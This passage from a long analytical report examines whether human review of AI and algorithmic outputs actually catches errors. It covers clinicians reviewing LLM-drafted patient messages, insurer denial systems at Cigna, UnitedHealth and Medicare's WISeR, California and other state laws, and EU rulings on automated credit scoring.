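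Reviewers appear to do much better in other results. In a pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample, and then saw the AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. The switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, and the paper reports the wrong switches as an automation bias rate of about 7%. That rate is not comparable with the two thirds in the portal simulation, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. The rate would be higher if it were calculated only from cases where the expert was right and the AI wrong.

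Some evidence also comes from real care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and the diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly, so the physicians with the assessment probably weren't copying it. But they could rely on their own consultation with the patient, which a clinician answering a portal message can't do. Researchers also can't plant dangerous errors in real consultations to test whether physicians notice them.

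### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, has made the best-known case against rules of this kind. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) is about public agencies, but its reasoning also applies to a clinic's inbox. Governments respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Green argues that people can't do the overseeing these policies rely on, and that the policies cause harm of their own by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and letting the vendor and the agency shift blame for the system's errors to the overseer.

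The experiments support the claim about human ability, but not in its strongest form. Physicians missed most of the planted errors in the portal messages, and 20 hours of training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan. But reviewers do much better under some conditions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

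The physicians were not randomly assigned to see convincing or unconvincing sources, and someone already inclined to agree with the AI may judge its sources more favorably. Still, a 92% rate of resistance is very good. These physicians could spot a wrong answer when they had something to check it against and the check failed. People can oversee algorithms, but they do it badly when the error is plausible, and perhaps worst when it is an omission, because a draft that never mentions diabetes contains no false statement about it for the reader to notice.

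The claim about legitimacy is harder to test. The portal study comes closest. In it, 19 of the 20 physicians sent at least one draft containing an error, and 15 of the 20 then called the drafts safe. If the reviewers are reassured, a hospital board that hears "a doctor reads every message" will be too. But no experiment here compares what organisations adopt with and without a review rule, and the live pilots suggest the opposite, since clinicians who ignore four drafts in five are hardly treating them as trustworthy. Green's conclusion about blame is better supported, because the clinician who clicks "send" is responsible for the message, however likely or unlikely they were to catch the error.

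None of this shows that the reviewer should be removed, though some people draw that conclusion. An August 2026 article in Medical Economics reports that when AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to check it made the results significantly worse. Removing the reviewer may be right for a narrow task with a good AI. But when a draft called ketoacidosis a stomach bug, sending it unreviewed would have been worse than a review in which five of 20 physicians caught the error. Green proposes that institutions should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. The obvious reply is that review can be designed better, and there is now some evidence for several designs.

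### Whether better design helps

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases. The live pilots changed prompts and counted edits, but did not test whether clinicians missed fewer errors when the review process changed.

In one trial, physicians did no better when they recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, although committing first should in theory make them harder to sway. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested the order with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Without AI, physicians scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

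This is discouraging for the remedy, but it doesn't test whether people catch errors, because the researchers planted none and the AI alone scored 87%. When the AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it will raise their scores. The results from Chanda and colleagues are more relevant. Their physicians all answered first, and still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to back the AI's mistake.

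Everett and colleagues also found that physicians' answers influenced the AI's. When physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. A second opinion is less useful when it is formed after seeing the first, so the software should not show the clinician's initial judgment to the model.

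If clinicians wrote a full answer to each portal message before seeing the AI draft, they would lose whatever time the draft saves. It would be quicker for them to read only the patient's message and choose "today", "this week" or "no visit needed" before the draft appears. That might catch a missed emergency, because clinicians would have to judge urgency, which the draft leaves out. This is a guess and should be tested.

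**Highlighting uncertain advice** has the best direct evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

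The traffic light rates a whole recommendation rather than individual passages. Marking passages would help reviewers catch a misspelt drug name but not a missing warning, because there is no text to mark, and two of the four errors in the portal study were failures to recognise an emergency. The light can also mislead, because it turns green if all three models miss the same problem, which gives the physician one more reason to stop looking, much as a plausible citation did in dermatology.

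The form of the explanation also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment with 101 radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning improved their diagnoses most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A reader can check each step of the reasoning for errors, but a list provides only alternatives from the same source.

**Limits on workload.** Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's comment to the Financial Times that human overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. The pathology experiment only partly supports giving them more time. Automation bias occurred at a rate of about 7% with or without time pressure, although under pressure the experts' estimates seemed to end up further from the truth when it occurred. The physicians in Pakistan had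 more than 12 minutes per case, much longer than anyone spends on a portal message, and the wrong advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. Enough time is probably necessary for a good review, but not sufficient.

Utah's pilots already use second physicians, but the state has published only how often they agree, not how many errors they catch. The portal study allows a rough estimate. Five of its 20 physicians noticed the ketoacidosis, so if a clinic had picked two of the 20 at random to review that draft separately, at least one would have noticed it about 45% of the time, compared with 25% for one reader. For an error that 13 physicians missed, a pair would catch it 59% of the time, compared with 35% for one reader. These are large gains for twice the labour, but pairs would still miss the ketoacidosis, the most dangerous error, more than half the time. The estimates also assume that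 neither physician reads less carefully because someone else is checking.

**Planted test errors.** A clinic could slip known errors into its own queue, as the experimenters did, and see which reviewers notice them. The software would have to stop any planted draft from reaching a patient. If reviewers caught 33 of 100 planted errors, the clinic would know its correction rate to within about nine percentage points, which it could not learn from agreement rates or edit counts.

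Planted errors may also make people more careful, but none of these trials tested this. Planting errors would make them more common, which should help if people become less vigilant when errors are rare. But in the portal study, more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, and physicians still missed most of them. Telling reviewers promptly about each error they miss may matter more than how often errors occur.

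### California's notice and its exemption

Human review serves a different purpose in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), or AB 3030. The law applies when a clinic, hospital or physician's office uses generative AI to write messages to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the top of an email and throughout a chat, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt.

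AB 3030 also exempts any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed", so the patient need not be told that AI generated it. According to the Medical Board of California (2024), lawmakers added this exemption by amendment. The law does not require a provider to approve AI messages, and under it an AI may send clinical information with no human involved, as long as the patient is told.

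The exemption makes some sense. If a physician has really checked a reply and made it their own, an AI label gives the patient little useful information, and the exemption gives clinics a reason to keep a clinician in the process. But the Act doesn't define "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum time, requires no record, and includes no test of whether the reviewer could have found an error. In the portal study, between 7 and 9 physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. If they had read the drafts, a Californian clinic could have sent those messages without a notice. The mother would have received advice about a stomach bug under her doctor's name, with nothing to suggest that she should question it.

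Clinics also have a motive to avoid the notice. Hu and colleagues describe a survey of 1,455 people who preferred AI-written replies to human ones but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved. In another study, volunteers rated replies labelled as human more empathetic than replies labelled as a chatbot's. Under the law, a clinic can omit the label after a quick approval as well as after a careful review. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the notice either way and having it say whether a clinician reviewed the message, or by exempting only clinics that test how many errors their reviewers catch.

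A newer Californian bill, AB 1979, came closer to regulating the review itself before lawmakers weakened it. The April 2026 version required clinics to ensure that a licensed professional *exercises* independent judgment when approving a decision based on an AI's output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) for May. By July, clinics only had to take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional *retains the ability* to exercise that judgment, according to the board's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) for August. A physician who sends 18 drafts without reading them still has that ability. The weaker wording is easier to enforce because a regulator can check whether the software lets a clinician reject a draft, but can't see whether the clinician exercised judgment.

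The July version also forbids clinics to let AI independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed people. AB 3030 alone does not forbid this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). On 30 September 2026 he vetoed AB 2575, which addressed protection for clinicians who override an AI's recommendation and who is responsible when they don't.

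## Insurance denials and the requirement that a clinician decide

American health insurers pay only for care they consider *medically necessary*, roughly, care that the patient's condition calls for. For expensive care they often require *prior authorisation*, which means the doctor must get the insurer's agreement to pay before treating the patient. Insurers also review claims after treatment and, during a long stay in a nursing facility, check whether the patient still needs to be there. National Law Review, a legal news site, describes prior authorisation as a way to avoid paying for unnecessary care.

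A denial is therefore a clinical judgement that saves the insurer money. When an insurer refuses to pay for a scan, it overrules the treating doctor. In the clinics and pilots above, the AI proposed care and a clinician could stop it. Here the software proposes a denial, and the clinician who must approve it usually works for the insurer. If that clinician misses an error, the patient bears the loss and the insurer saves money.

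### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, refused to pay for the test. A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed the denial letter. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that this doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

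The doctor was using a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had listed the conditions for which it would pay for certain tests and procedures. Software compared the codes on each claim for those services with the list, and if the diagnosis did not match, it sent the claim to a medical director as a proposed denial. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these proposals in batches without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. PxDx is closer to a lookup table than to a modern AI model, but both raise the question of whether the person who approves the output has reviewed the case.

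These denials were profitable because a doctor's signature cost so little. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and then a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and it did so after a company presentation estimated that PxDx would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year for the test and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. At $200 each, ordinary reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials saved.

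Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Appeals are therefore weak evidence about the denials that nobody contests. ProPublica later reported on a letter to Cigna from Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, which cited a reversal rate of about 80% for appealed denials of prior authorisation. If that rate applied to PxDx, and 5% of patients appealed, Cigna would reverse 12,000 of every 300,000 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among uncontested denials should be lower than 80%. Even if it were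 10%, more than 28,000 wrong denials would stand.

### What an average of 1.2 seconds shows

According to the internal records that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes each, the same claims would have taken 15,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 44 doctors.

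At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors could have reviewed very few claims at length. If they had spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred, they would have had no time left for the other 99.

Signing each claim in 1.2 seconds did not protect patients, even if the claims in a batch were nearly identical, which is the best defence of the figure. A doctor could study the policy on vitamin D tests once, decide that it is sound, and apply it to fifty claims with the same codes. This would be reasonable if nothing in a patient's file could change the answer, but the doctor would then have used judgement only in assessing the policy, and the signature on each claim would add nothing. If the file could change the answer, as it did for van Terheyden, 1.2 seconds is too short for the doctor to find out.

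Review time is much more useful for exposing a sham review than for proving that a review was real. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had plenty of time and still followed wrong advice. If a regulator set a minimum of three minutes, a reviewer could leave the file open and do something else. A company may also measure time to make its reviewers work faster. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on their decisions, and that Debby Day, a medical director, said her bosses had warned her to work faster or risk losing her job. Records of which documents a reviewer opened and how often reviewers reject the software's proposals would be harder to fake than time alone.

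### Cigna's answer and the lawsuit

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was designed to speed up payment for routine tests, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that PxDx is used after the patient has received care, so a denial leaves a bill but does not prevent treatment.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which gives both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that before approving a denial, medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. That list does not include the patient's medical record. The plaintiffs call this review superficial rubber-stamping.

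On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. Cigna's health plans required a medical director to decide on medical necessity, and Cigna had argued that it complied because its doctors used the algorithm. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Drozd found that this reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that it conflicted with the plain language of the plan. This is the clearest judicial statement so far that a doctor's signature alone does not amount to a decision. But Drozd was ruling on whether the plaintiffs had stated a plausible claim, so he has not found that Cigna's doctors did what the plaintiffs allege.

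Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs, whose insurance claims Cigna said PxDx had never evaluated. Patients often can't tell whether an algorithm handled their claim, and Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that proving it did can be difficult when the insurer says otherwise.

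A fourth plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, so two remain. Later that month, the parties proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask for permission to represent a class of patients. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

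### UnitedHealth's predictions of how long patients need care

A patient who has broken a hip may spend several weeks in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. If the insurer stops paying partway through, the patient has to go home or pay for the rest of the stay, so wrongly denying this care does much more harm than leaving a $350 bill unpaid.

The dispute over UnitedHealth concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital. It uses a tool, nH Predict, that compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long the stay in care will last. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth.

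The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises the plaintiffs' allegations. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to decide how much care to cover, and required employees to follow it under threat of dismissal. They also allege that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, and that the company answered successful appeals with new denials until patients gave up. The court assumed the allegations were true, as courts must at that stage, to decide whether the case could go ahead, but it has not found that any of them are.

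UnitedHealth rejects the central claim. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the patient's clinical information individually, without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to help plan the patient's discharge and choose when to review whether the patient still needs the facility.

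If this is accurate, a physician approves every denial at UnitedHealth. However, the tool could still influence denials by affecting when reviews happen. Payment may end at each review, and a low estimate of the patient's stay could bring the review forward. The company replies that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement. This could be checked against the company's data. If denials cluster around the discharge dates that nH Predict predicted, even for patients whose doctors wanted a longer stay, the physicians' decisions are less independent than they look.

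In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let two contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that its clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions, but not the tool's source code. The court did not decide in that order whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

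The same order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because naviHealth brought new staff and procedures along with the software, the figure can't show which of them caused the increase.

More recently, the patients have argued that they overpaid for plans that promised human decisions (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth wants to defend itself with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. A magistrate judge allowed it to add that defence on 1 September 2026 (*Scheduling Order*, 2026), and the company filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later.

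### California's SB 1120 and the laws that followed

The contract claims against UnitedHealth, and Drozd's reasoning about Cigna's plans, depend on each insurer's written promise that clinicians would decide. An insurer could avoid such claims by rewriting its promise, which is a good reason to put the requirement in a statute. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), also called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025.

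Under the Act, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains that insurers may use AI in their reviews, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, even in part. The software must use the patient's medical history and individual circumstances where they apply, and may not rely only on group data. The clinician must consider the patient's history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation.

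PxDx, as the former Cigna doctors describe it, would be hard to reconcile with these rules because it relies on diagnosis codes rather than a patient's medical history. The rules also cover any "software tool", so an insurer couldn't avoid them by arguing that a lookup table isn't AI. But the Act, like California's law on AI-written messages, sets no minimum time for a review.

Three states passed related laws in 2025, which an issue brief from the American Medical Association compares.

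| Law | Rule for denials | Would a batch signature satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2175 | The medical director must review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement | No |
| Nebraska LB 77 | An AI algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial, and insurers must disclose their use of AI | Possibly |
| Texas SB 815 | An automated system may not make a denial, "wholly or partly" | Probably not, if the system selected the denials |

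Arizona's law comes closest to requiring a real review. Earlier versions addressed AI, but the final one applies to recommendations from any source, so a doctor may not simply adopt a nurse's view either. In Nebraska, an insurer could argue that the doctor's signature is a second basis for the denial, in which case the law would in practice require only a signature. Texas restricts the software's part in a denial, so the law's effect depends largely on whether flagging a claim counts as "partly" making the decision. If it doesn't, a system like PxDx could continue there with a doctor's signature at the end.

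Federal law limits all of these statutes. In the UnitedHealth case, Tunheim cited a provision of the Medicare Act under which federal standards replace state law for Medicare Advantage plans, except for state rules on licensing and solvency. On that reading, SB 1120 probably can't protect a Californian whose Medicare Advantage plan stops paying for a nursing facility.

### Medicare's WISeR model

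Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began testing prior authorisation with AI in a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the test covers New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington and runs until the end of 2031.

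Each state has one technology company as its vendor. Before performing one of the selected services, such as repairing a fractured vertebra, a doctor can ask the vendor for authorisation. A doctor who doesn't ask faces a review before Medicare pays. The vendor's software compares the request with Medicare's coverage rules. This comparison may lead straight to an approval, known as an affirmation, but only a licensed clinician can decide that the request does not qualify.

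Vendors receive a percentage of what Medicare saves by not paying for care, according to National Law Review's *New WISeR Model Aims to Leverage AI Technology to Reduce Costs* (2025). The clinician who approves a denial therefore works for a company that earns more when requests are denied. Doctronic's reviewers in Utah faced the opposite pressure, because their employer wanted them to agree with approvals. WISeR vendors must also meet performance targets, according to the American College of Radiology. These targets may restrain a vendor, but a fixed fee per request would remove the financial motive to deny requests.

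The most informative early figures come from Texas. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, from a health insurance research centre, cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. Out of every 100 requests, 38 failed initially and physicians approved 22 of those, or 58%. The physicians were not simply confirming the initial results, despite their employer's incentive to deny requests. But the figures suggest that the initial screening was poor, or that many requests arrived with missing documents. Those 22 patients had to wait for a physician's review to get their approval.

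Providers quoted by the EFF, a digital rights group, describe patients in severe pain and requests that went unanswered for more than a month. These complaints come from people who dislike the programme, and they can't show how common such delays are. In a June letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for figures that could show this, namely decision times, denials, dismissals and appeals in each state. The Medicare Rights Center, which represents patients, worries that CMS may not publish denial rates or the vendors' payments.

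Doctors whose requests are usually approved can skip the reviews, but sources disagree on the threshold. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) puts it at 90% of at least ten requests, whereas Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) gives 80%. Virtix is the vendor in Washington, where the exemption started, so its figure is probably right for that state. A doctor with the overall Texas approval rate of 84% would qualify at 80% but not at 90%.

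KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicts only a modest effect in the first year. The programme may end before its six years are up, because a determination by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has exposed it to possible repeal.

### Whether only refusals need approval

WISeR requires a clinician to review a request before it is denied, but not before it is approved. California considered a broader rule. *SB 1120*, an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describes a draft that would have had a physician supervise AI decisions to approve, modify or deny care. The final Act bans software only from denying, delaying or modifying care. Read literally, though, its sentence reserving decisions about medical necessity for clinicians could still cover approvals.

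Checking only refusals makes sense mainly because a wrongful refusal is harder to undo than a wrongful approval. An insurer that wrongly approves a scan loses money, but can look for a pattern in later audits. A patient wrongly refused two weeks of rehabilitation may never walk as well again. The treating doctor has also already judged the care appropriate, so only a refusal overrides a clinician's judgment.

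For most plausible numbers, the formula for when a gate saves more than it costs gives the same result, which is that insurers should review refusals but not approvals. Suppose each review costs $20 and reviewers correct 60% of errors, and ignore the correct decisions they wrongly change. If 3% of approvals are wrong and each wastes $350, reviewing them saves $6.30 per case, less than the review costs. If 10% of refusals are wrong and each does $5,000 of harm, reviewing them saves $300 per case. If a wrong refusal only leaves the patient with a $350 bill, the saving falls to $21, which barely covers a $20 review and would not cover one that took $200 of staff time. In that case the insurer should usually pay the claim without review, as Cigna did before PxDx.

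Wrong approvals can also injure people. An unnecessary spinal procedure carries surgical risks, and Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that it was designed partly to stop harmful care. It could be worthwhile for clinicians to review approvals for services with such risks too. For most other services, checking a sample of approvals afterwards would find the software's mistakes without making every patient wait.

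A rule that covers only outright denials is easy to get around. If a doctor requests 30 days in a nursing facility and the software approves 10, the insurer may record an approval, although the patient has lost 20 days. California's ban on modifications prevents this. A dismissal for faulty paperwork could also have the same effect as a denial, without any clinician judging the patient's need. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) recognises both partial affirmations and dismissals, so counting only full denials would understate how much care the programme withholds.

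Delay is harder to deal with. If no clinician signs a refusal, the insurer has neither refused the care nor agreed to pay for it, and the patient still can't have the operation. Failing closed harms the patient, as it does when an emergency referral waits for approval. A gate on refusals therefore needs a deadline after which the insurer must pay. A shortage of reviewers would then cost the insurer money and give it a reason to hire more. Reviewers in a hurry might still accept the software's refusals too readily, which is automation bias again, so the insurer would also need to show that the reviewers had opened the file.

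## Credit scores and the legal test of human involvement

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that tells lenders how likely people are to pay their debts. SCHUFA scores people by placing them in groups with similar characteristics and looking at how each group has behaved.

OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but it wouldn't disclose the factors it had used or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

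A lender in this position can reply that it refused because of the score and doesn't know how the score was calculated. In the disputes over insurance denials, one company owned the software and employed the doctor who signed. Here one company owned the software and another signed the refusal, so each could say that the other had decided.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, to interpret the law. That court's 2023 ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen*, is better known as the SCHUFA judgment.

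### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. The Court of Justice of the EU reads this right as a prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

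The prohibition applies if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and its effects are serious enough. The Court found that SCHUFA's score met all three conditions. The term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will pay, and the calculation was automated. The effects were serious enough because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

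If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score to applicants, and the bank generally couldn't explain it. The Court saw a risk that companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The Court looked at whether the score was automated and how strongly the lender relied on it. On this reasoning, if low scores almost always led to refusal, the score would fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signed every refusal.

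The Court set no threshold for how much reliance on a score is too much, and "almost all cases" was a finding about this dispute. Whether a score counts as a decision also depends on what the lender does with it, so the same score could be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank and only information when it sends it to another, and SCHUFA may not know which applies.

Article 22 makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract between the person and the company responsible, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In each case the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards let people appeal a decision but don't require a human to approve it first, so a bank that relies on the contract exception may let its software refuse applicants and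 have a person review only the cases of those who object.

A bank can use the contract exception more easily than a scoring agency can, because OQ wanted a contract with the lender, not with SCHUFA. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one provision of German law could authorise SCHUFA's scoring. It had serious doubts about that provision, which regulates the use of scores but not their production. The Court of Justice of the EU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the provision was sufficient to authorise the scoring. If it wasn't, SCHUFA's scoring would breach the prohibition whenever lenders relied on it as heavily as the Wiesbaden court described.

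### What the applicant must be told

SCHUFA's other defence, trade secrecy, came before the Court in an Austrian case. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. An Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved".

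The Court of Justice of the EU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, settled what such information must include. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision. A company that believes the information includes a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The bare score and broad outline of the method that OQ got would probably no longer be enough.

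The words "actually applied" rule out a general leaflet about credit scoring. Suppose an agency tells an applicant that an unpaid phone bill from four years ago counted most against her, and that she would have passed without it. She can then show that the bill belonged to a previous tenant. A bank employee reviewing her case needs the same information to tell whether the reason for her low score is wrong.

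However, this duty to explain applies only to automated decisions. A lender that can show a person made the decision avoids both the prohibition and the explanation, so it has a motive to exaggerate the person's role. Californian clinics have a similar motive under the state's law on AI-written messages. A weak test of human involvement would therefore leave applicants worse off than no test, because they would lose the explanation and gain only a person's signature on the decision.

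### Three lenders and the test of a real decision

The Court has not defined a human decision in either case, but its reasoning in SCHUFA implies several requirements. If a low score leads to refusal whatever else is in the file, the employee isn't deciding anything. For the file to matter, the employee needs the authority to depart from the score without being penalised, and enough competence to know when to do so. They also need to have and use relevant information that the score doesn't already reflect, such as payslips or the reason for a missed payment. Even an experienced underwriter with full authority has little basis for disagreeing with the score if they see nothing else.

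Three invented banks show how this works. Each receives 1,000 loan applications, of which 300 score below the cut-off.

Aster has an employee sign all 300 refusals. The staff handbook allows exceptions, but there were only two last year. The score therefore determines the outcome, much as Cigna's software did when the company's doctors signed denials in batches. Aster needs one of the three exceptions to Article 22.

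Aster might reply that its score is excellent and that a careful employee would agree with it 298 times out of 300. The agreement rate can't rule this out. The Court's approach would probably still apply to Aster, because it depends on how reliably a low score leads to refusal. But to find out whether its reviewers are deciding, Aster could give them test applications with identical low scores, some of which contain proof that the unpaid debt was someone else's. If the reviewers refuse all of them, the file isn't affecting their decisions.

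**Birch** automatically approves everyone above the cut-off and has an employee review each refusal. The reviewer asks for payslips, phones the applicant if something is unclear, and lends to 60 of the 300 low scorers. Since the reviewer overrides the score in one of these cases in five, it is hard to say that the score determines the outcome. For refusals, Birch has the strongest case of the three for meeting the test of human involvement.

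No one reviews the other 700 applicants. Checking only refusals makes sense for most insurance claims, but approving a loan that the borrower can't repay harms both the borrower and the bank. If the score also sets the interest rate, someone just above the cut-off could pay far too much without anyone having looked at the file. Birch could rely on the contract exception for these applicants and offer them a human review on request. It could also send its reviewers the borderline cases on both sides of the cut-off. The German research institute HIIG, which has studied lending decisions, considers human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

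**Cedar**'s employees often override the credit score, lending to 120 of the 300 low scorers and turning down 100 of the other 700 applicants. The score clearly doesn't decide the outcome, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply, and applicants lose the rights that come with it. The high override rate is evidence that the employees have authority, but it doesn't show whether they are acting on good information, hunches or prejudice.

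### An experiment with fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied a problem close to Cedar's. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) ran a large experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, to test whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated by gender and nationality, and whether they would accept advice from one that didn't.

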